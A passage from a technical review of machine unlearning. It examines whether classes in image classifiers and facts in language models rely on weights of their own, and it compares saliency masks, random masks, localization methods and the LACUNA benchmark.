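In a simple network with four layers of filters, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60%, depending on the class. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% accuracy, it fell by almost 100%. The other nine classes lost little in either network, and Csordás and colleagues think even this small loss may be noise from the mask training. They conclude that each class depends heavily on weights the other classes do not need.

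The wrong answers show what the classes have in common. With the airplane weights removed, the network mistook airplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. It also confused trucks with cars and cats with dogs, and removing the weights for cats or dogs improved accuracy on the other class. The confusions were similar in all the networks, so they probably reflect the photos more than the network's design. Even without the airplane weights, an airplane photo still activates weights that respond to sky, which the bird and ship classes also use. A class can therefore depend on both shared and exclusive weights.

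Here, the weights "exclusive" to a class are those that the other classes can do without, which is a larger set than those that they do not use. In the toy network, suppose we leave out the dogs and train a mask on cats and trucks. Removing the long-front unit doesn't affect the output for the cat photo and lowers the truck's probability only from 0.95 to 0.91, so a mask trained with a penalty on every weight it keeps may well drop this unit. The dog photo would then produce the same activations as a cat, and its probability of "dog" would fall from 0.72 to 0.27. The unit would count as exclusive to dogs, although it also responds to trucks and helps the network to recognise them.

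The mask training may also exaggerate the damage to the missing class. When the training data has no airplanes, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so the loss falls whenever the mask makes the network less likely to give it. The test also measures only the network's answers, and a linear probe might still be able to identify airplanes from the internal activations.

The masks are fairly stable. When Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for the same pair of classes, the masks had an average Jaccard index of 0.93. Spare capacity matters more, as it did in their shuffled-digit tasks. They limit their conclusion about CIFAR-10 to networks with enough capacity for the data.

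One of their results seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. Both groups tested dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step. In AlexNet, dropout in the last layer of filters made every class depend less on any single unit in that layer. In the simple CIFAR-10 network, training without dropout reduced the damage to the missing class by roughly 30–40%, which suggests that dropout makes classes depend more on weights of their own. Redundancy could explain both results. Dropout leads a network to keep several copies of what it needs to recognise a class. Removing one unit leaves the other copies in place, but a learned mask can remove them all at once.

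### Circuits and their shared core

More recent work has studied vision transformers, networks that divide a photo into patches and use components called attention heads to pass information between the patches. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for a circuit, a set of connections between components that is enough to recognise one class. They took photos of the class and made copies in which image-editing software had painted over the object. Then, one connection at a time, they replaced the signal from the original photo with the signal from the copy. If this barely changed the class's score, they left the connection out of the circuit.

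In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for almost perfect accuracy on a class. These sets of connections, called circuits, overlapped more for related classes. In OpenCLIP, which matches images with text, the circuits for two breeds of corgi had much more in common with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which most resembled those for rifles. But two circuits found for the same class from different photos had a Jaccard index (the share of their combined connections that appear in both) of only 0.6–0.8. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since several overlapping sets of connections can do the same job. Part of the difference between two classes' circuits may therefore come from how the circuits were found.

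In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) measured how much the circuits of 100 ImageNet classes overlap in DeiT-III, a vision transformer. Zhang divided the network into 74,160 nodes, including attention heads and hidden units, and trained a mask for each class to select the nodes in its circuit, much as Csordás and colleagues did with weights. Nodes outside the circuit were fixed at their average activation, so they no longer carried information about the particular photo. The circuit had to reproduce the network's own decisions about whether a photo showed the class, including the wrong ones.

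An average circuit contained about 11,000 nodes (15.0% of the total). About 2,000 nodes (2.66%) appeared in at least 90% of the circuits, and this shared core made up about 18% of an average circuit. Random circuits of the same sizes would have had a core of only 0.19% of the nodes.

Zhang tested whether pruning, which permanently removes the least important weights, would give the classes smaller and more separate circuits. Language models trained with few nonzero weights have smaller circuits. Zhang pruned DeiT-III, trained it further to recover accuracy, and compared circuits that reproduced their network's decisions equally well.

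| Weights removed | Accuracy | Average circuit | Shared core | Core as a share of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 15.0% of nodes | 2.66% of nodes | 17.7% |
| 70% | 80.4% | 15.8% | 2.90% | 18.4% |
| 90% | 61.5% | 15.8% | 3.11% | 19.7% |

Pruning slightly enlarged both the circuits and the core as shares of the network. Further training without pruning also enlarged the circuits, but only by 0.24 percentage points. The pruned circuits contained about a third and a ninth as many weights as the original ones, but only because the whole network had fewer. Making a network sparser therefore does not necessarily make its classes easier to separate.

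Another experiment tested whether a circuit contains what its class depends on. Zhang removed 70% of the weights without further training, which harmed many classes, and then, for each class, put back only the removed weights in that class's original circuit. Summed over all classes, this reversed 93% of the drop in the correct class's log-probability. Putting back the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or between random nodes, reversed at most 42%, so one class's circuit is a poor substitute for another's even though the circuits overlap. Accuracy on the American alligator, the worst-affected class, fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when its circuit was restored.

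The figure of 15% is less certain than the comparison between networks. When Zhang quadrupled the penalty for each node in a test on 20 classes, the average circuit shrank from 20.6% to 7.5% of the nodes. Smaller circuits were less faithful to the network's decisions, so there is no single correct size.

### Shared and exclusive parts

Zhang's figures suggest that few nodes serve only one class. Since each of the 100 circuits contains 15% of the nodes, an average node belongs to 15 of them. Even outside the shared core, the average is about 13. Some nodes could still belong to a single circuit, but practically none would if circuits of this size were random. The units that Bau and colleagues studied have a similar distribution. In networks with hundreds of classes, most parts serve several classes, but each class has a limited set of parts that it depends on much more than most other classes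 do.

The evidence that a class has its own weights comes from networks with only ten classes and plenty of capacity. Sharing weights is less necessary in a large network with ten classes than in one with a thousand, so the near-total loss in ResNet-110 may not carry over to ImageNet. The studies also define sharing differently, so their findings could both be true of the same network. With learned masks, a weight counts as exclusive to a class if the network can classify the other nine without it, even if it normally uses that weight for them, while Zhang counts a node as shared if it appears in the circuits of many classes.

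Sharing also depends on the layer. Morcos and colleagues found that units become more selective with depth, and that removing early units does more damage than removing later ones. In VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found that the last layer of filters had more units that respond to whole objects than any other layer did. But in VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of the same design, Meyes and colleagues found that two of the later layers mattered most to overall accuracy, and that some layers mattered much more to certain classes than to others. They suggest that the information in those two layers is not duplicated elsewhere.

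Damage from removal is often reversible. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from each of those two layers in turn, then retrained the network on all its classes. After one pass through the training photos, the share of photos with the correct class among the network's five best guesses was within 1 percentage point of its original value. With about 80% of a layer's filters removed, retraining still brought this share to within 4 percentage points. Recognizing a class can therefore depend on one part of the trained network, but no longer require that part once the remaining weights have adjusted.

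## Whether saliency masks find weights that belong to one class

If some weights matter much more to one class than to the others, a forgetting method could change only those weights. SalUn (saliency unlearning) follows this idea. Fan and colleagues, who developed it, cite evidence that trained networks are partly modular, meaning that people can update some parts separately from others.

### How SalUn works

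SalUn first computes the mean-gradient score of every weight on the forget set and puts the top half of the weights in a mask. It then gives each photo in the forget set a random wrong label and trains the network on these photos together with the retain set. The loss is

loss = average loss on the forget set with wrong labels + α × average loss on the retain set with correct labels

where α sets the importance of the retain set. In each training step, only the weights in the mask change:

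new wᵢ = old wᵢ − η · mᵢ · gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient, η is the step size, and mᵢ is 1 if the weight is in the mask and 0 otherwise. To forget cats, the network trains on cat photos labeled as dogs or trucks, along with correctly labeled photos of the other classes.

Fan and colleagues tested SalUn on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Training on wrong labels left 10.67% accuracy on the forgotten class without the mask and 0.09% with it. Accuracy on test photos of the other classes was about 94.5% either way. SalUn took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for retraining. When the forget set was a random tenth of all photos, the mask reduced the gap to the retrained reference, averaged over four measures, from 7.15 to 1.15 percentage points.

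A mask determines both how many weights can change and which ones. To separate these effects, SalUn's mask has to be compared with a random mask of the same size. Fan and colleagues ran that comparison only on an image generator, where the random mask gave noisier pictures and damaged some of the other classes. Habbati and colleagues later ran it on ResNet-18 classifiers. They removed ten classes from CIFAR-10 and ten from CIFAR-100, one at a time, and repeated each removal with three random seeds.

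### How much the masks of two classes overlap

Before testing what the masks do, Habbati and colleagues measured how similar the SalUn mask of each class is to the masks of other classes, to a mask for the retain set, and to a mask for the same photos under random labels. Two masks of equal size with a Jaccard index of J share a fraction 2J / (1 + J) of their weights, so masks with an index of 0.397 share 0.794 / 1.397, or about 57%.

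| Mask of one class compared with | Jaccard, CIFAR-10 | Shared weights | Jaccard, CIFAR-100 | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another class | 0.397 | 57% | 0.405 | 58% |
| The retain set | 0.395 | 57% | 0.400 | 57% |
| The same photos with random labels | 0.674 | 81% | 0.727 | 84% |
| Chance | 0.333 | 50% | 0.333 | 50% |

The masks that Habbati and colleagues compare each contain about 5.5 million weights. The masks of two different classes share about 3.1 million weights, compared with 2.75 million expected by chance, so calling them "highly overlapping", as the paper does, overstates the result. By contrast, the SalUn and Fisher masks of a single class share more than 90% of their weights.

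The masks keep a larger fraction of the early layers than of the late ones, whereas the chance level of 50% assumes that they are spread evenly over the network. With the average fractions that Habbati and colleagues report for each layer, the chance level would be about 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on CIFAR-100. This unevenness therefore accounts for perhaps a third of the small excess over 50% on CIFAR-100.

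The figures in the table can't show that the classes use the same weights. A class's mask resembles the masks of other classes no more than it resembles the retain set's mask, and Habbati and colleagues conclude that SalUn would select largely the same weights for any class. But 43% of the weights in one class's mask are missing from another's, and classes with many weights of their own would also have masks that overlap little with each other and with the retain set's.

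The masks also depend strongly on the photos. When the photos stay the same and only the labels change, the masks share more than 80% of their weights. This could be because the photos show the same class, or just because they are the same photos. Comparing masks from two separate samples of cat photos would help decide between these explanations, but the study doesn't do this.

Any fixed mask would overlap with a random mask at chance level, even one that contains exactly the weights that a class needs. Habbati and colleagues take this level of overlap for each SalUn mask as further evidence that the choice of weights is no better than random, but it can't distinguish a good choice from a random one.

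### Random weights work as well

The main experiment compared four ways of choosing the weights to train: the SalUn mask, a Fisher mask, a random mask, and no mask. Each mask let half of the weights change. All four methods used the same starting network, loss and step size, and ran for ten training passes. All four reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%. Gao and colleagues also reached 0% without a mask, so the advantage that Fan and colleagues found for masking in class forgetting may depend on the training settings.

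The networks still held information about the forgotten class. Habbati and colleagues measured this with a test called prototype recovery. They averaged the internal activations for five photos of the class, then counted how many new photos of it had activations closer to this average than to the averages for the other classes.

| Network | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-10 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-100 |
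|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| SalUn mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained reference | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of weights made almost no difference, and all four methods left the class far easier to recover than retraining did. The comparison on CIFAR-100 is less informative because even an untrained network scored nearly as well as the retrained one.

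An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference simply because the data are noisy. Habbati and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out a difference larger than some margin. They chose a margin of 5 percentage points, slightly more than the variation between random seeds, and computed

t₁ = (d + 5) / (s / √n) and t₂ = (5 − d) / (s / √n)

where d is the average difference between two methods, s is the standard deviation of that difference across classes, and n is the number of classes, here ten. If both values exceed 1.83, the methods count as equivalent at the 5% significance level.

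On CIFAR-10, the SalUn and random masks differed by 0.6 points and easily passed the equivalence test (p < 0.001). On CIFAR-100 they differed by 1.2 points, but the classes varied so much that the test was inconclusive (p = 0.08). Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes for a conclusive result. A linear probe gave steadier results. The methods differed by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, and passed the equivalence test on both.

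Gao and colleagues compared SalUn with wrong-label training without a mask, but did not test a random mask. In six experiments on three datasets, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes differed by at most 2.4 points between the two methods. The mask seems to have little effect on how well a probe can identify the forgotten classes, even in ResNet-50, the larger network they used for Tiny ImageNet.

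The labels in the experiments of Habbati and colleagues seem not to have been random. They recorded which wrong answer each network gave most often, and found that for every CIFAR-10 class it was the same with the SalUn mask, the random mask and no mask. They attribute this to the geometry of the network's features, but each wrong answer was the next class in alphabetical order. The networks labeled airplanes as automobiles, automobiles as birds, and so on up to trucks, which they labeled as airplanes. On CIFAR-100, they labeled apples as aquarium fish and pears as pickup trucks.

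The code most likely gave every photo the next label on the list, because visual similarity doesn't explain this pattern and random labels would have spread the answers over many classes. The comparison between masks is still fair, because all of them had the same labels. But training does less to separate photos that all receive the same wrong label, which may have raised the prototype recovery on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with class averages and got 80.25% without a mask and 93.70% with SalUn, so a high recovery rate doesn't seem to depend on the shared label alone.

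A mask of half the network is also too coarse to show whether a class has a small set of weights of its own. Bau and colleagues nearly destroyed a network's ability to recognise ski resorts by removing 20 of the 512 units in one layer. Habbati and colleagues tried masks of 10%, 30% and 70%, but only on three classes per dataset, and SalUn had no consistent advantage over random masks at any size.

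The result may not carry over to other networks or other kinds of forgetting. Habbati and colleagues tested only the forgetting of whole classes, using ResNet-18 and small photos. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) compares a gradient-based mask with a random 10% mask for forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10. It reports that the gradient-based mask made training more efficient and preserved accuracy. That forget set contains photos from every class, so the mask was not used to find the weights of one class.

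### Do the late layers explain the result?

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equivalence to where the gradients are concentrated. Before any masking, the last two of ResNet-18's four main blocks and the output layer account for about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. They argue that every mask therefore acts on the same part of the network.

But the figures for the masks imply that these layers also contain about 94% of the network's weights. An even spread would give them 94% of the squared gradient, so the gradient is not especially concentrated there on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the early layers have more than their share. Training follows the gradient of the wrong-label loss, which is somewhat more concentrated in these layers on CIFAR-10, at about 99%, but not on CIFAR-100, at 89%. A simpler explanation is that any mask of half the network leaves millions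 of late weights free to change, which is more than enough to change the answers for one class.

Habbati and colleagues tested their explanation by freezing the last block and the output layer and training only the remaining 25% of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4% in every run, although this took more passes through the photos. Changes to the early layers alter the activations the late layers receive, so the network's answers can change even if the late weights do not. Habbati and colleagues accept that the result refutes part of their explanation.

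With the late layers frozen, prototype recovery on CIFAR-100 was 59.0%, compared with 25.5% for SalUn. The linear probe results were almost the same, at 92.2% and 92.5%. Which layers change therefore affects how tightly the photos of a class cluster, but has little effect on whether a probe can recognise them. Comparing SalUn with random masks could not show this, because both kinds of mask have most of their weights in the last block.

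Training can thus suppress a class through many different sets of weights, so a forgetting method's success with a given mask is no evidence that the mask contains the weights the class depended on.

### Recognizing a class the network never saw

Habbati and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could recognise photos of a forgotten class. In networks retrained without the class, the probe recognised 91.8% of its photos on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100. After SalUn, it recognised 98.0% and 92.5%. Most of the information the probe could use after forgetting was therefore also present in networks that had never seen the class.

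The probe learns from labelled photos of the missing class, but it can only combine features that the network learned for other classes. Hatami and colleagues' method removes class-specific directions from each layer, and they are not surprised if a class remains partly readable in the early layers.

The other classes determine whether such features suffice. Suppose we retrain the toy network on dogs and trucks only. Both have a long front, so the network does not need that unit and may never learn it. If it doesn't, cat and dog photos would both activate only the fur unit, and no probe could tell them apart. Suppose the training photos also include rabbits, which have fur but a short face. The network then needs the long-front unit to distinguish rabbits from dogs, and a probe can use the same unit to distinguish cats from dogs. The probe would need another feature to tell cats from rabbits.

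A network should be more likely to have the features a probe needs when more classes remain in its training data. Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes.

| Dataset | Classes left out | Original network | Retrained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 94.02% | 77.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 94.00% | 67.33% |
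| CIFAR-100 | 1 of 100 | 75.00% | 85.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 100 | 75.90% | 60.94% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 of 200 | 60.80% | 46.40% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 of 200 | 66.08% | 30.36% |

On each dataset, the probe did worse when more classes were missing. The ten missing CIFAR-100 classes formed two groups of related classes, so the classes most similar to each one were missing too. Part of the drop may instead have come from the probe having to tell the missing classes apart from each other.

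The accuracy depends heavily on the probe. For a retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Yong and colleagues found only 45.14%, about half of what Habbati and colleagues found. Yong and colleagues trained their probe for just ten passes in small steps, while Habbati and colleagues fitted a logistic regression. With the weaker probe, the original network still scored 98.20%, and a network treated with the forgetting method SSD scored 70.24%. Information about the class was probably present in all these networks but harder to extract after retraining, which would also explain the large gap in prototype recovery. Habbati and colleagues trained their retrained networks for only 40 passes, compared with 182 for the originals, so some of their gap may come from shorter training.

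Retraining therefore does not make a class unreadable. A stricter standard would require the network to weaken features that it also uses for other classes, which is likely to reduce its accuracy on those classes. Gao and colleagues came close to testing this by tying each class's row in the last layer to the average activations for that class, so that a forgetting method could no longer succeed by changing the row alone. With a method called UNSIR, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 31.16%, compared with 77.35% for the retrained network. Accuracy on the other classes was 91.79%, about 3 points lower than after retraining. On Tiny ImageNet this gap was nearly 6 points. Without any probe, the network still recognised 12.91% of the photos of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, so it did better on the stricter internal test than on the ordinary one.

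Measuring how much easier the class is to recover than in a retrained network can show whether a trace comes from having seen the class. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, did this without real photos to restore the class. They generated random activation vectors, passed them through the last layer, and kept the vectors that the network classified most confidently as examples of the other classes. They labelled the least confident ones as the forgotten class. Then they trained only the last layer on these vectors and tested it on real photos.

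This procedure could restore the class after several forgetting methods, but only some of those methods left it easier to restore than retraining did. For the others, recovery is not evidence that a trace of the class remained. The experiments covered ResNet-18 and two vision transformers, so this problem is not limited to one kind of network.

Retraining can also produce features that the original network lacked. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves this with a small artificial example. One signal in the data predicts the label everywhere. A second signal predicts it correctly on the retain set and wrongly on the forget set, and is scaled so that the two effects cancel out. The original network learns only the first signal. Without the forget set, however small it is, the second signal becomes useful, and a retrained network relies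 on it. Training on random labels does not reach the same solution, even when it includes the retain set.

They also removed 20% of the training data from a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, then froze each network and trained a new output layer to recognise flowers. The retrained network reached 90.29% accuracy and the original 89.71%, but SalUn reached only 80.40% and random labels without a mask 75.46%. The forgetting methods therefore damaged features that retraining would have kept or replaced. SalUn's mask may have limited the damage, but the experiment did not include a random mask for comparison.

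## Whether facts in language models have weights of their own

A language model has no row of output weights for each fact, so deleting a fact is not as simple as deleting a classifier's cat row. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) using the same output weights for every subject. To forget that the Space Needle is in Seattle, it has to stop answering "Seattle" to that question but still give the right city for other landmarks. If the fact has weights of its own, they must be in the layers below the output.

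Researchers have mostly looked for them in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate with attention heads in a transformer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, describe a common view of the MLP as a memory with two matrices of weights. The first matrix computes a coefficient mᵢ for each hidden unit. The second holds a list of numbers for each unit, called its value vector vᵢ. The MLP's output is

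Σᵢ mᵢ · vᵢ

In this view, a question about the Space Needle gives large coefficients to some units, whose value vectors supply the information that leads the model to answer "Seattle". Localization is the attempt to find the weights that store such a fact.

### Where a fact appears and where an edit works

One localization method, causal tracing, has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations.
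2. Repeat the prompt with random noise in the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer recognises the subject.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the outputs of a few neighbouring MLPs with the recorded ones.
4. Measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

In this example, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some MLPs raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect for those layers would be 0.5.

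ROME, an editing method, makes a model state a falsehood instead of a fact by changing one matrix in one MLP. Its designers chose an early-to-middle layer because causal tracing had its largest effects there on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this reasoning holds for individual facts by tracing 652 of them in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. ROME and a related method usually edit layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

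ROME generally did not work better on the facts that tracing placed in the edited layer, as it should have if the location mattered. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including one closer to forgetting, which was to erase a fact by making the correct answer less likely. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

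Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit to one layer can then override what the others contribute. They also point out that causal tracing shows where activations carry information, not where to change the weights. Both the tracing and the editing work on whole layers, each with more than 100 million weights in its MLP, so the study doesn't show whether a fact has its own weights within a layer.

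### Neurons that memorized texts share

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested methods for identifying the neurons responsible for a text that a model can recite. In one test, they trained new information into a small set of weights and checked whether the methods could find those weights. In the other, they switched off the neurons a method had picked out for a text from the original training and measured how much of that text the model lost.

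*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that switching off these neurons often affected the model's memory of other texts too. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as showing that memorized texts largely share the neurons that localization methods identify. Many kinds of scene similarly needed the same filters in VGG-16, but depending on the same neurons doesn't make the texts inseparable. The neuron may be the wrong unit to look for, and some researchers instead divide a network into parameter components, each of which can involve weights from many neurons.

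### Choosing weights in the language model

Like SalUn, forgetting methods for language models often train only the parts of the network that score highest for the forget set. Lee and colleagues compared three such scores with choosing the parts at random. They first trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and OLMo2 (7 billion) on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. The forget set was a tenth of these pairs.

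The first score, Activations, multiplies the size of a unit's coefficient by the length of its value vector. MemFlex selects value vectors whose gradients on the forget set are large and point in a different direction from their gradients on the retain set. WAGLE multiplies weights by their gradients and subtracts a penalty for likely harm to the retain set. In each case, Lee and colleagues trained the top 10% of the value vectors with NPO, a loss that makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model.

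A method can look better just because it stopped at a different point in the trade-off between forgetting and retention. Lee and colleagues therefore compared the whole trade-off. They mixed the weights of the original and the treated network in different proportions, from 0% to 100% treated in steps of 5%, and tested every mixture. Their measure of memory was extraction strength:

extraction strength = 1 − (share of the answer the model needs as a prompt before it completes the rest exactly)

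They plotted retention against forgetting and took the area under the curve, where a larger area is better. They also recorded TOFU's own forgetting score when the network's general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its original value. This score is negative, and values closer to zero are better. Before any forgetting, it was −20.37 for Llama and −21.10 for OLMo2.

| Value vectors trained | Llama, area | Llama, forgetting score | OLMo2, area | OLMo2, forgetting score |
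|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random choice did best on both measures in both models. Lee and colleagues then repeated the comparison between WAGLE and random choice with 5% of the vectors, with a different loss, and with individual weights instead of vectors. WAGLE's area was only 0.005 larger in the first two cases, and its forgetting score was worse in all three.

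The scores seem to identify influential vectors. Lee and colleagues chose training step sizes that brought every method close to complete forgetting, and the random vectors needed steps six times as large as those for Activations and WAGLE. Changing the selected vectors evidently has a stronger effect on the model's answers, including those it should keep.

### When the right place is known

The scores might have failed only because they picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew where the forget set was:

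1. They trained a model on the retain set only, which gave them a retrained reference.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only these on the forget set.
3. They tried to make the model forget, in one version by changing the same vectors and in another by changing a different random 10%.

They repeated this with five random seeds and four forgetting methods. WGA and NPO make the old answers less likely, DPO also rewards answers such as "I don't know", and RMU pushes the internal activations for the forget set in a random direction. The table gives the average area under the trade-off curve.

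| Method | Llama, other vectors | Llama, true location | OLMo2, other vectors | OLMo2, true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Knowing the true location improved the area in four of eight cases and never changed it by more than 0.007, which is less than the variation between seeds. The forgetting score gave a similar result. None of the 16 differences was close to statistical significance (the lowest p-value was 0.31). Lee and colleagues did not run an equivalence test like the one Habbati and colleagues used, but the differences in area are small enough to make a large hidden advantage unlikely. On a second dataset, of 2,025 invented personal records, the areas were 0.482 with the true location and 0.473 without it.

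These methods mostly train on the model's answers, which may give little guidance about which weights to restore, so Lee and colleagues also trained Llama to match the retrained reference's MLP outputs in every layer. Changing the other vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the vectors that held the forget set. They conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for forgetting to succeed.

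Changing one value vector can cancel a fact stored in another because an MLP adds up its value vectors. Suppose v₁ stores a fact and, on some prompt, has a coefficient of 1 and contributes (2, 0) to the output, while v₂ has a coefficient of 0.5. Subtracting (4, 0) from v₂ cancels the contribution of v₁ exactly. The same change would do harm on other prompts that use v₂ unless further changes made up for it. But in Llama, 10% of the value vectors contain about 190 million weights, which is plenty for such adjustments when the forget set has only 400 questions.

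In the example, v₁ still contains the fact, so a later change to v₂ could bring the answer back. Changing v₁ itself might have removed the fact permanently. Lee and colleagues measured the models' answers and, in one test, their MLP outputs, but they didn't test how easily the knowledge could return. They also caution that their result may not hold for models trained in the ordinary way, because they confined the forget set to a tenth of the vectors.

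### LACUNA

LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, tests whether forgotten knowledge returns, using models that store the knowledge in known sets of individual weights. Boglioni and colleagues started from an OLMo2 model with 1 billion weights and an OLMo3 model with 7 billion, and continued training them on ordinary text mixed with data about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, excluding a few parts such as the last two layers. The groups shared none of these weights.

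Ordinary text could change every weight, but text about a person could change only the weights in the mask for that person's group. This technique is based on gradient routing. With masks of 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized enough of the data to be useful. With 5%, both did, but they still memorized less than models that could use all their weights.

Three groups made up the forget set and three the retain set. Boglioni and colleagues then applied forgetting methods and gave every weight a score for how much it had changed, or how far it had moved back towards its value before memorization. They define precision as

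precision = P(a random storage weight scores higher than a random other weight)

Here the storage weights are those in the masks of the three forget groups. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one gets 1. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported the best result for each method.

They tested three existing methods. SimNPO trains the whole network to make the unwanted answers less likely. AlphaEdit changes MLP matrices in a few early-to-middle layers, and MemFlex changes whole modules that it selects with gradients. For comparison, they built OracleGrad, which is given the mask of the forget set and changes only the weights in that mask. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The table shows the results for email addresses. Recall is the percentage of tokens in the correct answer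 that the model still gets right, and the last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | Precision | Recall, forget set | Recall, retain set | MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |
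| 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

OracleGrad's high precision is almost guaranteed, because it is allowed to change only the right weights. The test puts AlphaEdit and MemFlex at a disadvantage. They choose whole layers or modules, and the masks are scattered through all of them, so no such choice could raise precision much above 0.5. However, their precision was no better within the parts they did choose. SimNPO could have found the right weights, but hardly did. Its precision in the 1B model rose slightly, to 0.519, when the storage weights of the retain set also counted as correct, so it didn't single out the weights of the people it was supposed to forget.

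Output-level forgetting did not require precision. In the 7B model, MemFlex reduced recall of email addresses as much as OracleGrad did, although its precision was at chance. But it did more hidden damage, reducing the probability that the model gave to the correct answers in the retain set to almost zero, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad. For phone numbers, SimNPO reduced recall further than OracleGrad did in both models (to 1.7% against 6.3% in the smaller one and 1.1% against 11.0% in the larger). But it lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of data, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5.

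To test whether the models could recover the data, Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the treated models to answer questions about other people, whose data the models had memorized but who were in neither set. They then asked about 100 people from the forget set and counted those whose data the models revealed at least once in 200 attempts. The models revealed many email addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise changes erase data instead of hiding it.

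The other types of data support this less well. SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, despite their very different precision. For licence numbers, the data that came back belonged to the same people with both methods. Some data may be hard to forget wherever the changes are made. After unlearning with MemFlex, usually one of the least resistant methods, the 7B model revealed no phone numbers.

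Besides being given the mask, OracleGrad uses a different loss from SimNPO and changes far fewer weights. In the 1B model, the retain set counted one-fifth as much as the forget set in OracleGrad's loss, and one three-hundredth as much in SimNPO's. The comparison lacks a control that runs OracleGrad with a random mask of the same size. Lee and colleagues ran that kind of control and found no benefit from targeting the right location, but they did not try to recover the knowledge. Running LACUNA's recovery test with both the true mask and the random one would show whether the location matters for lasting removal.

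LACUNA stores information about different people in separate weights by design, but ordinary training does not require this. Even if the right mask clearly performed better, that would show only that knowing where a fact is stored helps when it is stored in particular weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in very localized places. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data might confine it to particular weights from the start.

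### Evidence that the place matters

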